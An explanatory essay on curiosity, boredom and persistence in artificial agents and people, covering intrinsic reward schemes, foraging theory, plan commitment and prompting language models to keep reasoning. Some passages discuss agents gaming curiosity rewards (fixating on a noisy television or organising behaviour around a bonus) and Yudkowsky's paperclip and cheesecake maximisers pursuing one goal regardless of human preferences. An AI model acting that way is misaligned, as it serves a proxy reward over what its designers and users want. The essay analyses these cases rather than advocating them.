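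One reader of the argument suggested starting with a trained language model instead of a mind that learns from scratch, since the model might be able to pursue goals from the outset. Such a model can also learn from people's past exploration which surprises are worth investigating. The agent that Rentschler and Roberts built from a language model is only a partial example, because they also trained it on random actions.

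A model trained on text would still have to discover what nobody had written down, but it would already know how to do so. The argument for early curiosity is therefore strongest for minds that learn everything from their own experience, which is the case its supporters had in mind. They think today's language models are too unlike a brain to be evidence for or against the argument.

The experiments with birds and boxes also suggest that age is a poor guide to when a drive should fade. The forgetful bird never acquired a memory, so it needed its bonus for life. In the version with empty boxes, the reward for opening them had to last through 10,000 steps in which opening them brought no food. Singh and colleagues make this point about "shaping rewards", extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and that lose their influence as the agent learns. If the reward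 for opening boxes had lost its influence before the food arrived, the agent would have stopped opening them just before this became useful. A drive can safely fade once the agent has another way to achieve what the drive achieved, which may happen at any age, or never.

### What should a curious agent be rewarded for?

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building curiosity and boredom into neural networks. Singh and colleagues credit him with first suggesting the approach most later work has followed, which is to define a special reward and leave the rest to an ordinary learning algorithm. Researchers have since defined that reward in several ways.

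- **Novelty.** The agent earns more for things it has seldom observed. A common formula is *1/√n*, where *n* is how many times it has made the observation, counting this one. The first time earns 1, the second 0.71 and the hundredth 0.1.
- **Prediction error.** The agent earns more for results it didn't expect. If it gave a result a probability *p*, the reward can be *log₂(1/p)* bits. A result it was sure of earns 0, one it thought had an even chance earns 1 bit and one it thought had a 1 in 8 chance earns 3 bits.
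- **Learning progress.** The agent earns more when its predictions are getting better. If the fuse robot's guesses about delivery times are out by 10 minutes on average, then by 6 and then by 5, it earns 4 and then 1. If they never get any better than 5, it earns nothing more, although it is still wrong. A variant called compression progress measures how much more briefly the agent can describe its past after learning something.
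- **Information gain.** The agent earns more when its beliefs about how the world works become more certain. A robot that learns which of two equally likely wiring diagrams is correct earns 1 bit.
- **Empowerment.** The agent earns more where its actions have more influence on what it will observe. Two buttons that reliably turn on different lights are worth 1 bit and four are worth 2 bits, but buttons connected to nothing are worth 0.

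Counting visits is hard when no two observations are exactly the same, as with camera images. Random network distillation, which Alet and colleagues could express in their programming language, instead estimates novelty with two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change. The second is trained to match the first's output on whatever the agent observes, and the reward is the difference between their outputs. After many visits to a place, the two outputs there are close, so the reward shrinks and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

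### The noisy television

Suppose the fuse robot passes a television showing random static made of 100 dots, each black or white with equal chance. It can't predict the next picture, so it gets a prediction-error reward of 100 bits for every picture, however long it watches. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible pictures, so it will practically never see the same one twice, and a reward based on how often it has seen each exact picture also stays at its full amount. A robot driven by either reward may never leave the television. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

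Rewarding learning progress was meant to keep a robot from getting stuck watching television static. The robot's predictions about static never improve, so it gets no reward for watching once it has stopped trying to find a pattern. A reward for information gain also falls to 0, because knowing what the last picture looked like gives the robot no information about how the television works.

An agent can get stuck like this even without a television. In another world that Sorg and colleagues built, the shortest route to the worm led through a dark room two squares long, and the bird's sensor couldn't tell the two squares apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and out of the same side of the room, each time expecting it might come out on the other side. A reward for wrong predictions would have given it another reason to keep going in.

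The best reward that Sorg and colleagues found instead penalised the bird heavily for being in places where its model was persistently wrong, so the bird took the long way round. It ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for a bird rewarded only for eating. The bird's movements failed at random 10% of the time, but this did not trigger the penalty, because Sorg and colleagues averaged the errors over time, and a correct model's errors cancel out even when the world is partly random.

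The same reward included a small bonus for untried actions, which shrank each time the bird repeated an action. The bird needed this bonus because its model was wrong everywhere at first, and it would never have learned anything if it had avoided all its errors. The reward therefore combined early, fading curiosity with an aversion to things the bird couldn't learn. It also worked in a second world, where the obstacle was a giant fan. There, the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps with the reward from the dark room, close to the 80.6 it ate with a reward chosen for that world.

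### One chance to ask

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked what an agent would do if it were perfectly good at collecting rewards like these. They invented a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a choice that it can't undo:

- If it chooses to inspect, the display tells it whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank for good.
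- If it chooses to play, the display doesn't tell it this, but stays on. Whenever the agent presses a button, it shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that is random.

The agent can hear the alarm in either case. It also knows exactly how the display works, including the odds for each colour, so playing with it can't teach the agent anything.

Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether an agent could use its own record to fake the record it would have had if it had chosen differently. An agent that inspected can do this perfectly by picking buttons as a playing agent would, tossing coins for the colours and copying down what it heard from the alarm. But an agent that played can't reliably fake the answer it would have got by inspecting. If the alarm has been silent for a million steps, it may ring on the next one or never ring, and any rule for guessing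 will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. Inspecting is therefore strictly better as exploration.

The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance the alarm never rings, a 25% chance it rings at the first opportunity, a 12.5% chance it rings at the second, and so on. We can use these odds and the researchers' formulas to compare the rewards of the two choices.

| Reward | Play | Inspect |
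|---|---|---|
| Novelty, total over 1,000 steps | can earn at least 85 | at most 65 |
| Prediction error from the display after the first step | 4.7 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment, long-run average per step | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Information gain from the first step | 0 | 1 bit |

For prediction error, the table counts each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. Under any of the first three rewards, the best possible agent skips the inspection and plays with the display. The display keeps producing several kinds of observation, which the novelty reward favours. Its colours remain unpredictable, so the agent receives 1 bit of prediction-error reward for each one. Its buttons continue to control the digit, which is enough for empowerment. Viteri and colleagues proved that the agent prefers playing under novelty over any fixed period of at least 64 steps, and under prediction error and empowerment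 however much it discounts the future.

An agent rewarded for empowerment, or influence over its surroundings, would ignore ordinary television static because it can't affect it, but is drawn to a noisy television with a remote control because the buttons work. In a separate small environment, Viteri and colleagues tested a reward for keeping actions and their results as varied as possible. Among agents that act only on their current situation, every optimal one read the one informative signal only a third of the time.

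Viteri and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring the faked record to be accurate in every possible case, including those in which the alarm rings extremely late. The playing agent counts as having explored badly because it fails that standard. But by the agent's own odds, ten silent opportunities cut the chance that the alarm will ever ring to 1 in 1,025, so if it trusted those odds, it would soon know nearly as much as an agent that had inspected. Even so, the three rewards would make the agent give up a free and immediate answer for something it could simulate with a coin, and the delay would matter if it had to act before the alarm's first opportunity.

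### When the rewards do work

A reward for information gain makes the agent inspect if it adds up rewards over any fixed number of steps, or if it discounts later rewards. The preference disappears only if the agent adds up rewards forever without discounting. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm, and listening alone will eventually remove all of it, on average. Inspecting removes some of it sooner, but the total is 2 bits either way, so without discounting the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

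Even this exception disappears for a large class of problems, in which there are finitely many ways the world could be and the agent gives each a probability above 0. Viteri and colleagues proved that total information gain then rewards every strict improvement in exploration. If some available way of acting would let the agent fake every possible record, the agents that earn the most reward are exactly those that act in such a way.

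When the number of possible worlds is finite, an agent with a small enough average error can't make a serious mistake in even the least likely world. With four equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 1% means the error in any one world is at most 4%. The alarm example has no such limit, because for any time the alarm might ring, there is a later and less likely one. The result also covers some infinite sets of worlds, under extra conditions that keep the worst-case error small when the average error is small.

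How the agent measures changes in its beliefs also matters. Suppose four coins lie under a cloth, so there are 16 equally likely arrangements of heads and tails. The agent can either see all four at once, or see three one at a time and never the fourth. One way to measure the change in its beliefs is to add up how much the probability of each arrangement changes.

- Seeing all four coins moves one arrangement from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0. The total is 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875.
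- Each coin the agent sees by itself doubles the probability of half of the remaining arrangements and rules out the other half. The total is 1 for each coin, or 3 for three coins.

An agent rewarded for this kind of movement prefers to learn less, because it can then change its mind more often. Information gain favours the better choice, since it gives 4 bits for seeing all four coins and 3 bits for seeing three. A reward based on squared changes in probability also favours seeing all four.

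Compression progress, which developed from Schmidhuber's idea, is harder to judge. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two buttons, where one reveals a fact about the world and the other gives the result of a coin toss. If the designers fix the agent's compression method before the buttons are assigned, in at least one of the two arrangements the agent can earn the maximum reward without ever learning the fact. An agent whose compressor already contained information about the possible arrangements might do better, but they leave that case open.

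These proofs are about agents that maximise their rewards perfectly, while the birds in the experiments couldn't plan or remember well enough to do so. A forgetful bird benefited from the bonus for doing things it hadn't done recently, but a much better planner that cared mainly about the bonus might organise everything it did around collecting it. Designers who give a weak agent such a reward therefore have a reason to reduce it as the agent improves.

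Sometimes no reward can make an agent learn everything. Viteri and colleagues give the example of a machine with two unknown facts that will reveal only one of them, whichever the agent asks for first. The agent then cannot learn the other, whatever it is rewarded for.

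## Is boredom needed to stop an agent repeating itself?

An agent has to notice when its current activity yields less food, money or information than it could get elsewhere, and then switch. In people, boredom often prompts the switch. Biologists have worked out when an ideal forager should move on, and their answer doesn't depend on the animal feeling anything.

### When to leave a berry bush

Suppose a bird feeds at bushes that are 4 minutes' flight apart. It eats the easy berries first, so the amount it eats at each bush grows with the square root of the time it spends there, from 1 gram after 1 minute to 2 grams after 4 minutes and 3 grams after 9 minutes. If it stays t minutes at each bush, each round of flying and feeding takes t + 4 minutes, and it eats an average of √t ÷ (t + 4) grams a minute.

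| Minutes at each bush | Grams eaten | Average per minute, including flight | Rate of eating when it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

The best stay is 4 minutes. A bird that leaves after 1 minute spends too much time flying, and one that stays for 16 minutes spends too much time hunting for the last berries.

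The ecologist Eric Charnov published the general rule, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. A forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the best average it can achieve across the whole habitat. To see why, call the total gain after t minutes g(t) and the travel time T, so that the average is g(t) ÷ (t + T). While the bird is eating faster than this average, staying longer pulls the average up. Once it is eating more slowly, staying pulls the average down. The average is therefore highest when

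*g′(t) = g(t) ÷ (t + T),*

where g′(t) is the current rate. For the berries, g′(t) is 1 ÷ (2√t). Setting this equal to √t ÷ (t + 4) gives t + 4 = 2t, so t = 4.

The bird leaves the bush before it has eaten all the berries, and how many remain depends on the rest of the wood. If the bushes were 9 minutes apart, it should stay for 9 minutes. Now suppose they are 4 minutes apart again, but half of them yield twice as much as the others. The best average rises to about 0.40 grams a minute, and the bird should spend 6.4 minutes at a rich bush and only 1.6 at an ordinary one. The ordinary bush hasn't changed, but the bird should leave it sooner because it can now do better elsewhere.

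To follow the rule, an agent needs to know its current rate of gain and its long-run average. The fuse robot could track both as it searched, and move to the next bin when its current rate fell to the average. It wouldn't have to dislike the old bin. In practice, both numbers can be hard to estimate. If fuses turn up in clumps, a few minutes without finding one don't show that a bin is poor, and a robot in an unfamiliar warehouse doesn't know what average to expect.

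People respond similarly to what their time is worth. In two studies reported in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, healthy volunteers adjusted how soon they acted based on how much reward they lost by waiting. When they lost more by waiting, they also performed unrewarded actions more vigorously.

### Is boredom a measure of what else you could be doing?

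Most formal theories of learning leave out boredom. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that such theories would naively predict that someone who practises for 14 hours without a break would perform about as well as someone who practises for an hour a day over two weeks. But the first person would almost certainly become tired or bored and make many more mistakes.

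Psychologists have often explained this by saying that mental work uses up a resource such as glucose. Agrawal and colleagues doubt it because vision is among the brain's largest uses of glucose, yet recognising faces doesn't seem to be more tiring than arithmetic with long numbers.

In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort instead measures opportunity cost, the value of what else a person could do with the same mental capacity. *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue* extends this to boredom: a task should feel more boring when something more rewarding is available. The ordinary berry bush became less worth staying at for the same reason. Kurzban's group also noted that people always have the option of daydreaming. *Feeling the force* explains that daydreaming is rewarding straight away, and that people can do it by taking some of their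 attention off the task. A harder task leaves less room for daydreaming, so it has a higher opportunity cost.

Agrawal and colleagues wanted a more exact theory that specifies the alternatives and explains why boredom grows with time. They suggest that boredom signals the value of exploring, while fatigue signals the value of resting, because a resting brain can replay its experiences and learn more from them. In their model, an action is worth its expected reward plus the value of the information it would bring. They cite the UCB1 bonus as a typical rough estimate of that information's value.

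An agent that follows UCB1 can look bored, because it may switch from a task it has repeated many times to one it has neglected, as the fuse robot did with its two cupboards. Agrawal and colleagues likewise find that changing uncertainty makes their agents go back and forth between tasks. A reward for learning progress would have a similar effect, since it falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn.

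The evidence for these theories is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Helton and Russell had people do a vigilance task, which meant watching for occasional signals. Partway through, some people rested, some switched to a different task, and some carried on. Those who rested did best afterwards, and those who carried on did worst. Those who switched did better the less the other task had in common with the first. This fits the idea that rest is useful for processing experience, but a resource that people use up and then recover would explain it about as well. Extra pay is a better test. It should help if people get worse because they no longer think the task worth the effort, but not if they have run out of a resource such as glucose.

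Embrey, Mason and colleagues tested the theory more directly in *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort* by changing the alternative and leaving the main task alone. In their first experiment, raising the payment for the alternative changed neither how people felt about the main task nor how well they did it. In the other two, changing how enjoyable the alternative was affected people's ratings of effort and boredom, but not their speed or accuracy. The feeling therefore depended partly on the alternative, as the theory predicts, but performance didn't change as expected. A signal to leave might still affect when people quit, which speed and accuracy don't measure.

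### What does the unpleasant feeling add?

The most likely reason boredom feels bad is that working out that an activity is worse than its alternatives doesn't by itself make you leave it. In a mind with several competing motives, like the ones Sloman and Croucher described, an unpleasant feeling can keep interrupting what the mind is doing until something changes. It can also make someone look for a better activity before they have thought of one.

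An agent whose calculations directly control its actions doesn't need a painful feeling of boredom to stop repeating itself. In their essay for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that chooses whichever action it predicts will score best. When an action scores worse than expected, the AI changes its predictions and therefore its plans. It doesn't need a particular alternative in mind to move on, just as a bird eating berries can leave a bush without having another one in mind, because it compares its current gain with an average.

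Boredom can also mislead. One participant in an online debate gave the example of a professional poker player who has to keep playing the best strategy known through a year-long losing streak. Poor results are a reason to reconsider, but a player who understands the odds may have good reason to put them down to bad luck. A drive to get away from whatever has lately been unrewarding would push the player to abandon the strategy either way. The participant thought curiosity and a desire to do things that work would be better motives. Someone replied that evolution uses punishment for situations that are worse than doing nothing, and that being stuck in a useless activity is one of them.

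### Would an efficient agent end up doing one thing for ever?

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the value of the future. He argues that people want a steady supply of new things to learn and experience for its own sake, rather than as a way to get things done, even if evolution first gave them the desire because it made them explore.

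This human boredom is selective. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with learning from evidence, although both are repetitive. But playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be boring, and slightly changing the colours each time wouldn't help. Yudkowsky concluded that we should seek novelty in activities that are less basic than breathing and less general than thinking.

He warned against reasoning that every rational agent has to explore and will therefore get bored. His counterexample is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses some of its resources to look for better methods and the rest to apply the best method it has found. As the search turns up smaller and smaller improvements, the AI puts less into searching, and eventually it makes paperclips the same way over and over. Its decision to stop searching is much like the bird's decision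 to leave a bush.

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a version in which the AI can't calculate the best result in advance. It wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, never making the same cake twice. When it no longer expects any noticeable improvement, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found. It knows that people would find this boring, but that gives it no reason to stop.

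The AI would explore very thoroughly first, because using up one galaxy in a billion to test recipes is worthwhile if it makes the cheesecake from the rest better by more than about one part in a billion. After that, it would never try anything new again. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a recipe's tastiness stays the same once the AI has learned it, and that the AI has no built-in dislike of repetition. They argue that a mind without such a dislike wouldn't choose to acquire one.

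A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom*, apparently Tim Tyler, replied that boredom is "a universal instrumental value". By boredom he meant the tendency to avoid going back to the same places, which an agent needs in order to search efficiently. The paperclip maker in the example has run out of things to find, so it doesn't get bored, but efficient agents in general aren't in that position. In another discussion, Tyler said that a gold-mining agent wouldn't get bored of digging holes but would get bored of unprofitable scientific research.

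Much of this disagreement is about what "boredom" means. Another reader asked Tyler whether he would also say that an efficient machine feels hunger when it needs fuel, and Tyler explained that he meant only observable behaviour, such as no longer repeating oneself. Yudkowsky accepts that capable agents will behave like this when it helps them, but denies that they will value novelty for its own sake. Tyler's gold miner doesn't value it that way either. It gives up research because research makes no money, and it would dig holes for ever if that always paid best.

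Other commenters questioned whether people value novelty as much as Yudkowsky thinks. One pointed out that many people happily go on winning in the same way for years. Others said that people don't get bored with anything that serves a further goal, such as making Mario jump to get him over the next gap. On this account, human boredom would be very like the gold miner's. But people do get bored in well-paid, monotonous jobs, even when they know they couldn't earn more elsewhere.

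### What if the world keeps changing?

People also disagree about whether exploration would ever end. Tyler thought it would take an extremely long time, because an agent spreading through the galaxy would need enormous experiments to learn how to do it well. In a separate debate, someone argued that even a paperclip maker might face an endless supply of hard mathematical problems. An opponent replied that in games where we can get close to perfect play, variety tends to disappear as players improve. Middling players use many strategies, but perfect play in chess endgames consists of moves that happen to win but make no sense to people.

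The perfect chess endgame stays perfect because the rules never change and no better move remains to be found, but the routes through a warehouse can change. Suppose the fuse robot makes one delivery a day by a route that takes 10 minutes. Another route takes 12, but each day there is a 1% chance that someone permanently clears it, cutting the time to 8. The robot can find out only by taking that route. Trying it every *k* days wastes about 2/*k* minutes a day, and discovering the improvement late wastes about 0.01*k* minutes a day on average. The total waste is smallest when *k* is √200, so the robot should try the other route about every 14 days. If the daily chance were 0.01%, it should try about every 141 days, and if the route could never change, it should never try it again.

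Tyler is right that an efficient agent keeps exploring in a changing world. It also keeps exploring when it has intelligent rivals, who may find a way to defeat anything it does too predictably. But this exploration doesn't produce the future Yudkowsky wants. The robot still takes its usual route on 13 days out of 14, and takes the other one only to check for an improvement. The amount of variety depends on how often the world changes, and an agent that wanted only efficiency wouldn't object to a world that changed less.

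### Catching a loop without getting bored

An agent that never gets bored may still need some way to notice that it is stuck. Suppose the fuse robot has no memory, always acts the same way in the same situation, and works in a warehouse where each action always has the same result. If it ever returns to exactly the same situation, it will forever repeat what it did in between.

A separate program can catch a robot in a loop by storing every situation the robot has been in and stopping it when one comes up again. If the program can simulate the robot, it doesn't need to store past situations. It can run two simulated robots, with the second taking two steps for each step of the first. Once both are in the loop, the second gains one step at a time until it catches up with the first, which shows that the robot is stuck.

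The hard part of detecting a loop is deciding what counts as the same situation. If the description includes the time, no situation ever repeats and the program never finds a loop. If it leaves out how many boxes the robot has unloaded, unloading the fortieth box looks the same as unloading the thirty-ninth, and the program stops the robot while it is doing useful work. People face the same question when they decide that a video game with slightly different colours is still the same game.

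Repeating an action can also be sensible when results depend on chance. If a working door opens on 70% of pushes, the robot should push again after one failure. The chance that such a door stays shut five times in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. An engineer could therefore program the robot to try another door after five failed pushes, and it would seldom give up on a door that worked.

A limit on the total number of steps is cruder. It ends every loop, including those no program detects, but a limit of 1,000 steps also ends a job that needs 1,001. The bird's rule is more flexible, because a robot that compares its recent progress with its usual progress can leave a job that has stalled and stay with a long one that is going well. None of these methods requires the robot to want novelty.

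### Watching for something that almost never happens

Boredom can be a serious problem when someone's job is to watch for a rare event. Suppose an operator monitors a machine that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a fault in any minute, and missing a fault loses 50,000 points. Watching is then worth an average of 5 points a minute, so she should keep watching even if she could earn 2 points a minute from other work. But there is a 55% chance that she will see no fault in her first 100 hours. If she judged by those hours alone, watching would seem to earn nothing, and even daydreaming would seem better.

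The bird's rule works because its recent berries are a good guide to the next ones. Here the operator can learn very little from the recent past. A machine that judged its work only by recent reward would make the same mistake and abandon its post, and so would one with a strong enough drive for novelty.

An ordinary monitoring program doesn't have this problem. It compares a sensor reading with a limit the same way the millionth time as the first. If it shares a processor with other programs, watching still takes capacity they could use, but engineers can give it its own processor or run a second copy. The operator can't copy herself to keep watch while she does something more interesting.

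A program without boredom may keep repeating a check that no longer works. If someone unplugs a sensor and the reading stays at its last safe value, the program may go on checking it for years, while a bored operator might wonder why nothing ever happens and go to look. Engineers can address this by occasionally sending a test alarm through the sensor and checking that the program responds.

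## Is persistence needed to finish long tasks?

A bird can decide when to leave a berry bush by how fast it is eating. That doesn't work for proving a theorem or repairing a program, which may bring no reward until the last step. An agent that left whenever its recent results were poor would never finish such a task, while one that never left could be stuck forever on the first problem it couldn't solve.

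### When is another try worth it?

Suppose the fuse robot is trying to open a jammed locker. Success is worth 100 points and each try costs 2. If the locker can be opened at all, each try has a 5% chance of opening it. If someone has welded it shut, no try will ever work. Let q be the probability, on the robot's current evidence, that the locker can be opened. One more try is worth

*q × 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 5q − 2,*

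so the robot should continue while q is above 0.4. It only has to consider the next try, because every failure lowers q. Once a try isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either.

A failure is 0.95 times as likely if the locker can be opened as if it is welded shut, so each failure multiplies the odds that it can be opened by 0.95. If the robot starts with even odds, the probability q that the locker can be opened is 0.411 after seven failures, and another try is still just worth it. After eight failures q is 0.399, and the robot should stop. If the robot starts out 90% sure that the locker can be opened, q doesn't fall below 0.4 until the 51st failure.

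The table shows the robot's average score if its starting estimate is accurate.

| | 50% of such lockers can be opened | 90% can be opened |
|---|---|---|
| Give up after 8 failures | 2.1 | 16.6 |
| Give up after 51 failures | −23.2 | 39.9 |

Both robots follow the same rule and differ only in what they believe about lockers, though an onlooker might call the one that tries 51 times determined and the other a quitter. A robot that was completely certain the locker could be opened would never stop, because even after 1,000 failures it would still value the next try at 3 points.

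As with curiosity, an agent that regularly underestimated its chances would do better to correct its estimates than to become reluctant to quit. That reluctance would also keep it working on tasks that really are impossible, such as opening a locker that is welded shut.

### Continuing because you have started

By its fiftieth failure, the more optimistic robot has spent 100 points, which is all that an open locker is worth, so it can no longer make a net gain. It should still try once more, because those points are gone whether it continues or not, and the next try is expected to earn slightly more points than it uses. Economists call spending that can't be recovered a sunk cost. A robot that kept trying after 51 failures because it had already put in so much work would be treating the sunk cost as a reason to continue.

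Having started a job can be a good reason to finish it if there is now less left to do. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for each of a job's ten stages and gains 80 for finishing. It shouldn't start. But if it has completed three stages by the time it learns how many points each one loses, it will lose only 70 more on the other seven, so it should finish and gain the 80.

A robot that only calculates will quit if we cut the payment to 60 after the third stage, even if its work up to then looked like a drive to finish.

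### Why commit to a plan?

So far, we have assumed that the robot can recalculate q after every try without losing any time. Real agents can't do this, and the philosopher Michael Bratman based his case for commitment on that fact. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treated intentions as parts of larger plans that guide an agent's later reasoning. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this idea into an outline design for artificial agents.

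The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and make its conclusions out of date. A settled plan reduces how much the agent has to think about. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can work out how to get there, ignore any option that would make her miss it, and arrange the rest of her day around it. She can also leave details open, such as how to pay for a book she plans to buy on the way back.

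Bratman and colleagues concluded that plans should resist reconsideration, because a plan saves no thought if the agent keeps asking whether to change it. But agents don't know the future, so they must also be able to drop a plan when something unexpected happens. They proposed a design in which a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, while an override lets certain kinds of conflicting options through for consideration.

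They illustrated the difficulty with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off with a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty screen.

- She finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. She reconsiders and turns it up, which is far cheaper than a new tube, so reconsidering was worthwhile.
- She finds that the old tube can be repaired. After a complicated comparison she decides that repair is slightly better, but the comparison takes so long that she would have done better to fit the new tube straight away.
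- She finds a spare tube of another kind, which is slightly better than hers, and ignores it. This is a mistake if comparing the two would have been quick, and sensible if it would have kept her from more important work.

No design can get all these cases right. If an agent deliberated about a new option only when this would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, the fact that it was deliberating would already settle the answer, and it might as well adopt the option immediately. A designer therefore has to choose whether to risk wasting time on pointless deliberation, with a sensitive override, or missing opportunities, with an insensitive one. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive if it noticed that it was deliberating too much.

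Their argument gives a bounded agent a good reason to persist, but it doesn't require the agent to care about finishing. Rosie drops her plan to replace the tube as soon as she sees a much cheaper repair. Her commitment only limits how often she reconsiders the plan, and an agent that could think instantly and without using any resources wouldn't need that commitment.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

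Researchers tested these ideas in a simulation called Tileworld, where a robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. *Introducing the Tileworld* proposed that the best way for an agent to manage its own thinking would depend largely on the environment.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better, because the bold ones kept heading for targets that had disappeared. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their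 actions worked.

A simpler example shows why persistence can either help or hurt. Suppose a robot walks at one step a second towards a target ten steps away. The target may disappear during any step, and if it does, the robot has to start again with another target ten steps away. A bold robot doesn't find out whether its target has disappeared until it arrives, while a cautious one stops after each step to check.

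| Targets reached in 1,000 seconds | 1% chance of disappearing at each step | 10% chance at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 35 |
| Cautious, each check takes 0.1 seconds | 86 | 49 |
| Cautious, each check takes 1 second | 47 | 27 |
| Bold, with an alarm when the target disappears | 95 | 54 |

Quick checks are worthwhile only in the faster-changing world, and slow ones aren't worthwhile in either. The robot with an alarm does best in both, because it neither stops to check nor keeps walking towards something that is no longer there. The alarm serves as Bratman's override. In practice, an alarm also uses resources, and it detects only the changes its designers thought of.

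### Telling a language model to keep going

Language models are a good test of whether persistence has to come from a drive, because developers can add it from outside. A chatbot normally writes one reply and waits for the user, but a programming agent has to read files, change code and run tests many times before it has a useful result. A model that behaves like a chatbot will therefore stop too early.

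OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends reminding GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request, to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. In OpenAI's own tests, the three reminders together raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, by close to 20%. We can't tell how much of this came from persistence, because OpenAI gives a separate figure only for the planning reminder, which raised the score by 4%.

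In its full prompt for the test, OpenAI also tells the model that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet and that it must not finish before solving it. In the locker example, this amounts to setting q to 1, so the robot never has a reason to stop. These instructions are reasonable for a test made up of bugs that programmers have already fixed. But in ordinary work some requests are impossible, and an agent that took the second instruction literally would continue until something else stopped it.

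Developers can also reduce persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes one prompt that tells the model never to hand back a task because it is uncertain, and another that limits it to two tool calls and lets it answer before it is sure. A third tells it to stop searching once about 70% of the top results point to the same place. If a few sentences can change an agent's persistence this much, at least some of that persistence comes from its instructions.

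### Making a model reason for longer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and produce a special marker when they finish reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 worked problems. To keep it reasoning, a program replaced the marker with the word "Wait" whenever it appeared, and the model continued from there. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

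On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the method raised the model's score from 15 correct answers to 17 (50.0% to 56.7%). The improvement levelled off by the sixth time the program stopped the model from finishing. Doing this too often could also send the model into a repetitive loop.

Making the model continue did not by itself raise its scores. When the program removed the marker twice but added no word, the competition score stayed at 50.0%. The score on 500 other mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, and the score on 198 advanced science questions fell from 57.6% to 55.1%. With "Wait" added, the three scores were 53.3%, 93.0% and 59.6%. Some of these differences are tiny, and the gain on the competition is a single problem. But they suggest that the extra reasoning helped mainly when the added word led the model to check its work.

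Later research found the benefit unreliable. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a model improved when the program added "Wait" a fourth time, then got worse at the fifth. Most or all of the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores came from cutting the model's reasoning short, which lowered its scores. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a signal trained for the purpose. This signal produced larger gains than "Wait", but no significant improvement where "Wait" hadn't helped.

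### Staying with one idea

A model can also reason at great length without persisting with any one idea. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models used 225% more tokens on average in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. One model went through 25 lines of thought in a single answer. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

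Frequent switching might cause the mistakes, or the model might switch because the problem is too hard for it and nothing it tries works. To find out, Wang and colleagues gave two other models the correct answer and had them assess whether each abandoned line of thought could have led to it. By their assessment, more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line that could have.

I don't find that figure very convincing. In a check of the method, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the lines of thought that led to wrong answers. If such errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of approving at least one of ten useless lines in a response.

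Changing the model's behaviour gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues divided the odds of words such as "alternatively" by about 20 during the first 600 tokens of each new line of thought. The table shows the results on the same 30 competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

| Model | Score without penalty | Score with penalty | Switching words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
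| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

All three models improved, so some of the switching was probably harmful. But the model that reduced its switching words least gained the most, while DeepSeek-R1 used 59% fewer switching words and gained only one point. Much of DeepSeek-R1's switching was apparently harmless, or helped about as often as it hurt. A longer penalty didn't always help either. QwQ's score on problems from earlier years fell from 39.4% to 38.0% when a very strong penalty was extended from 300 to 600 tokens.

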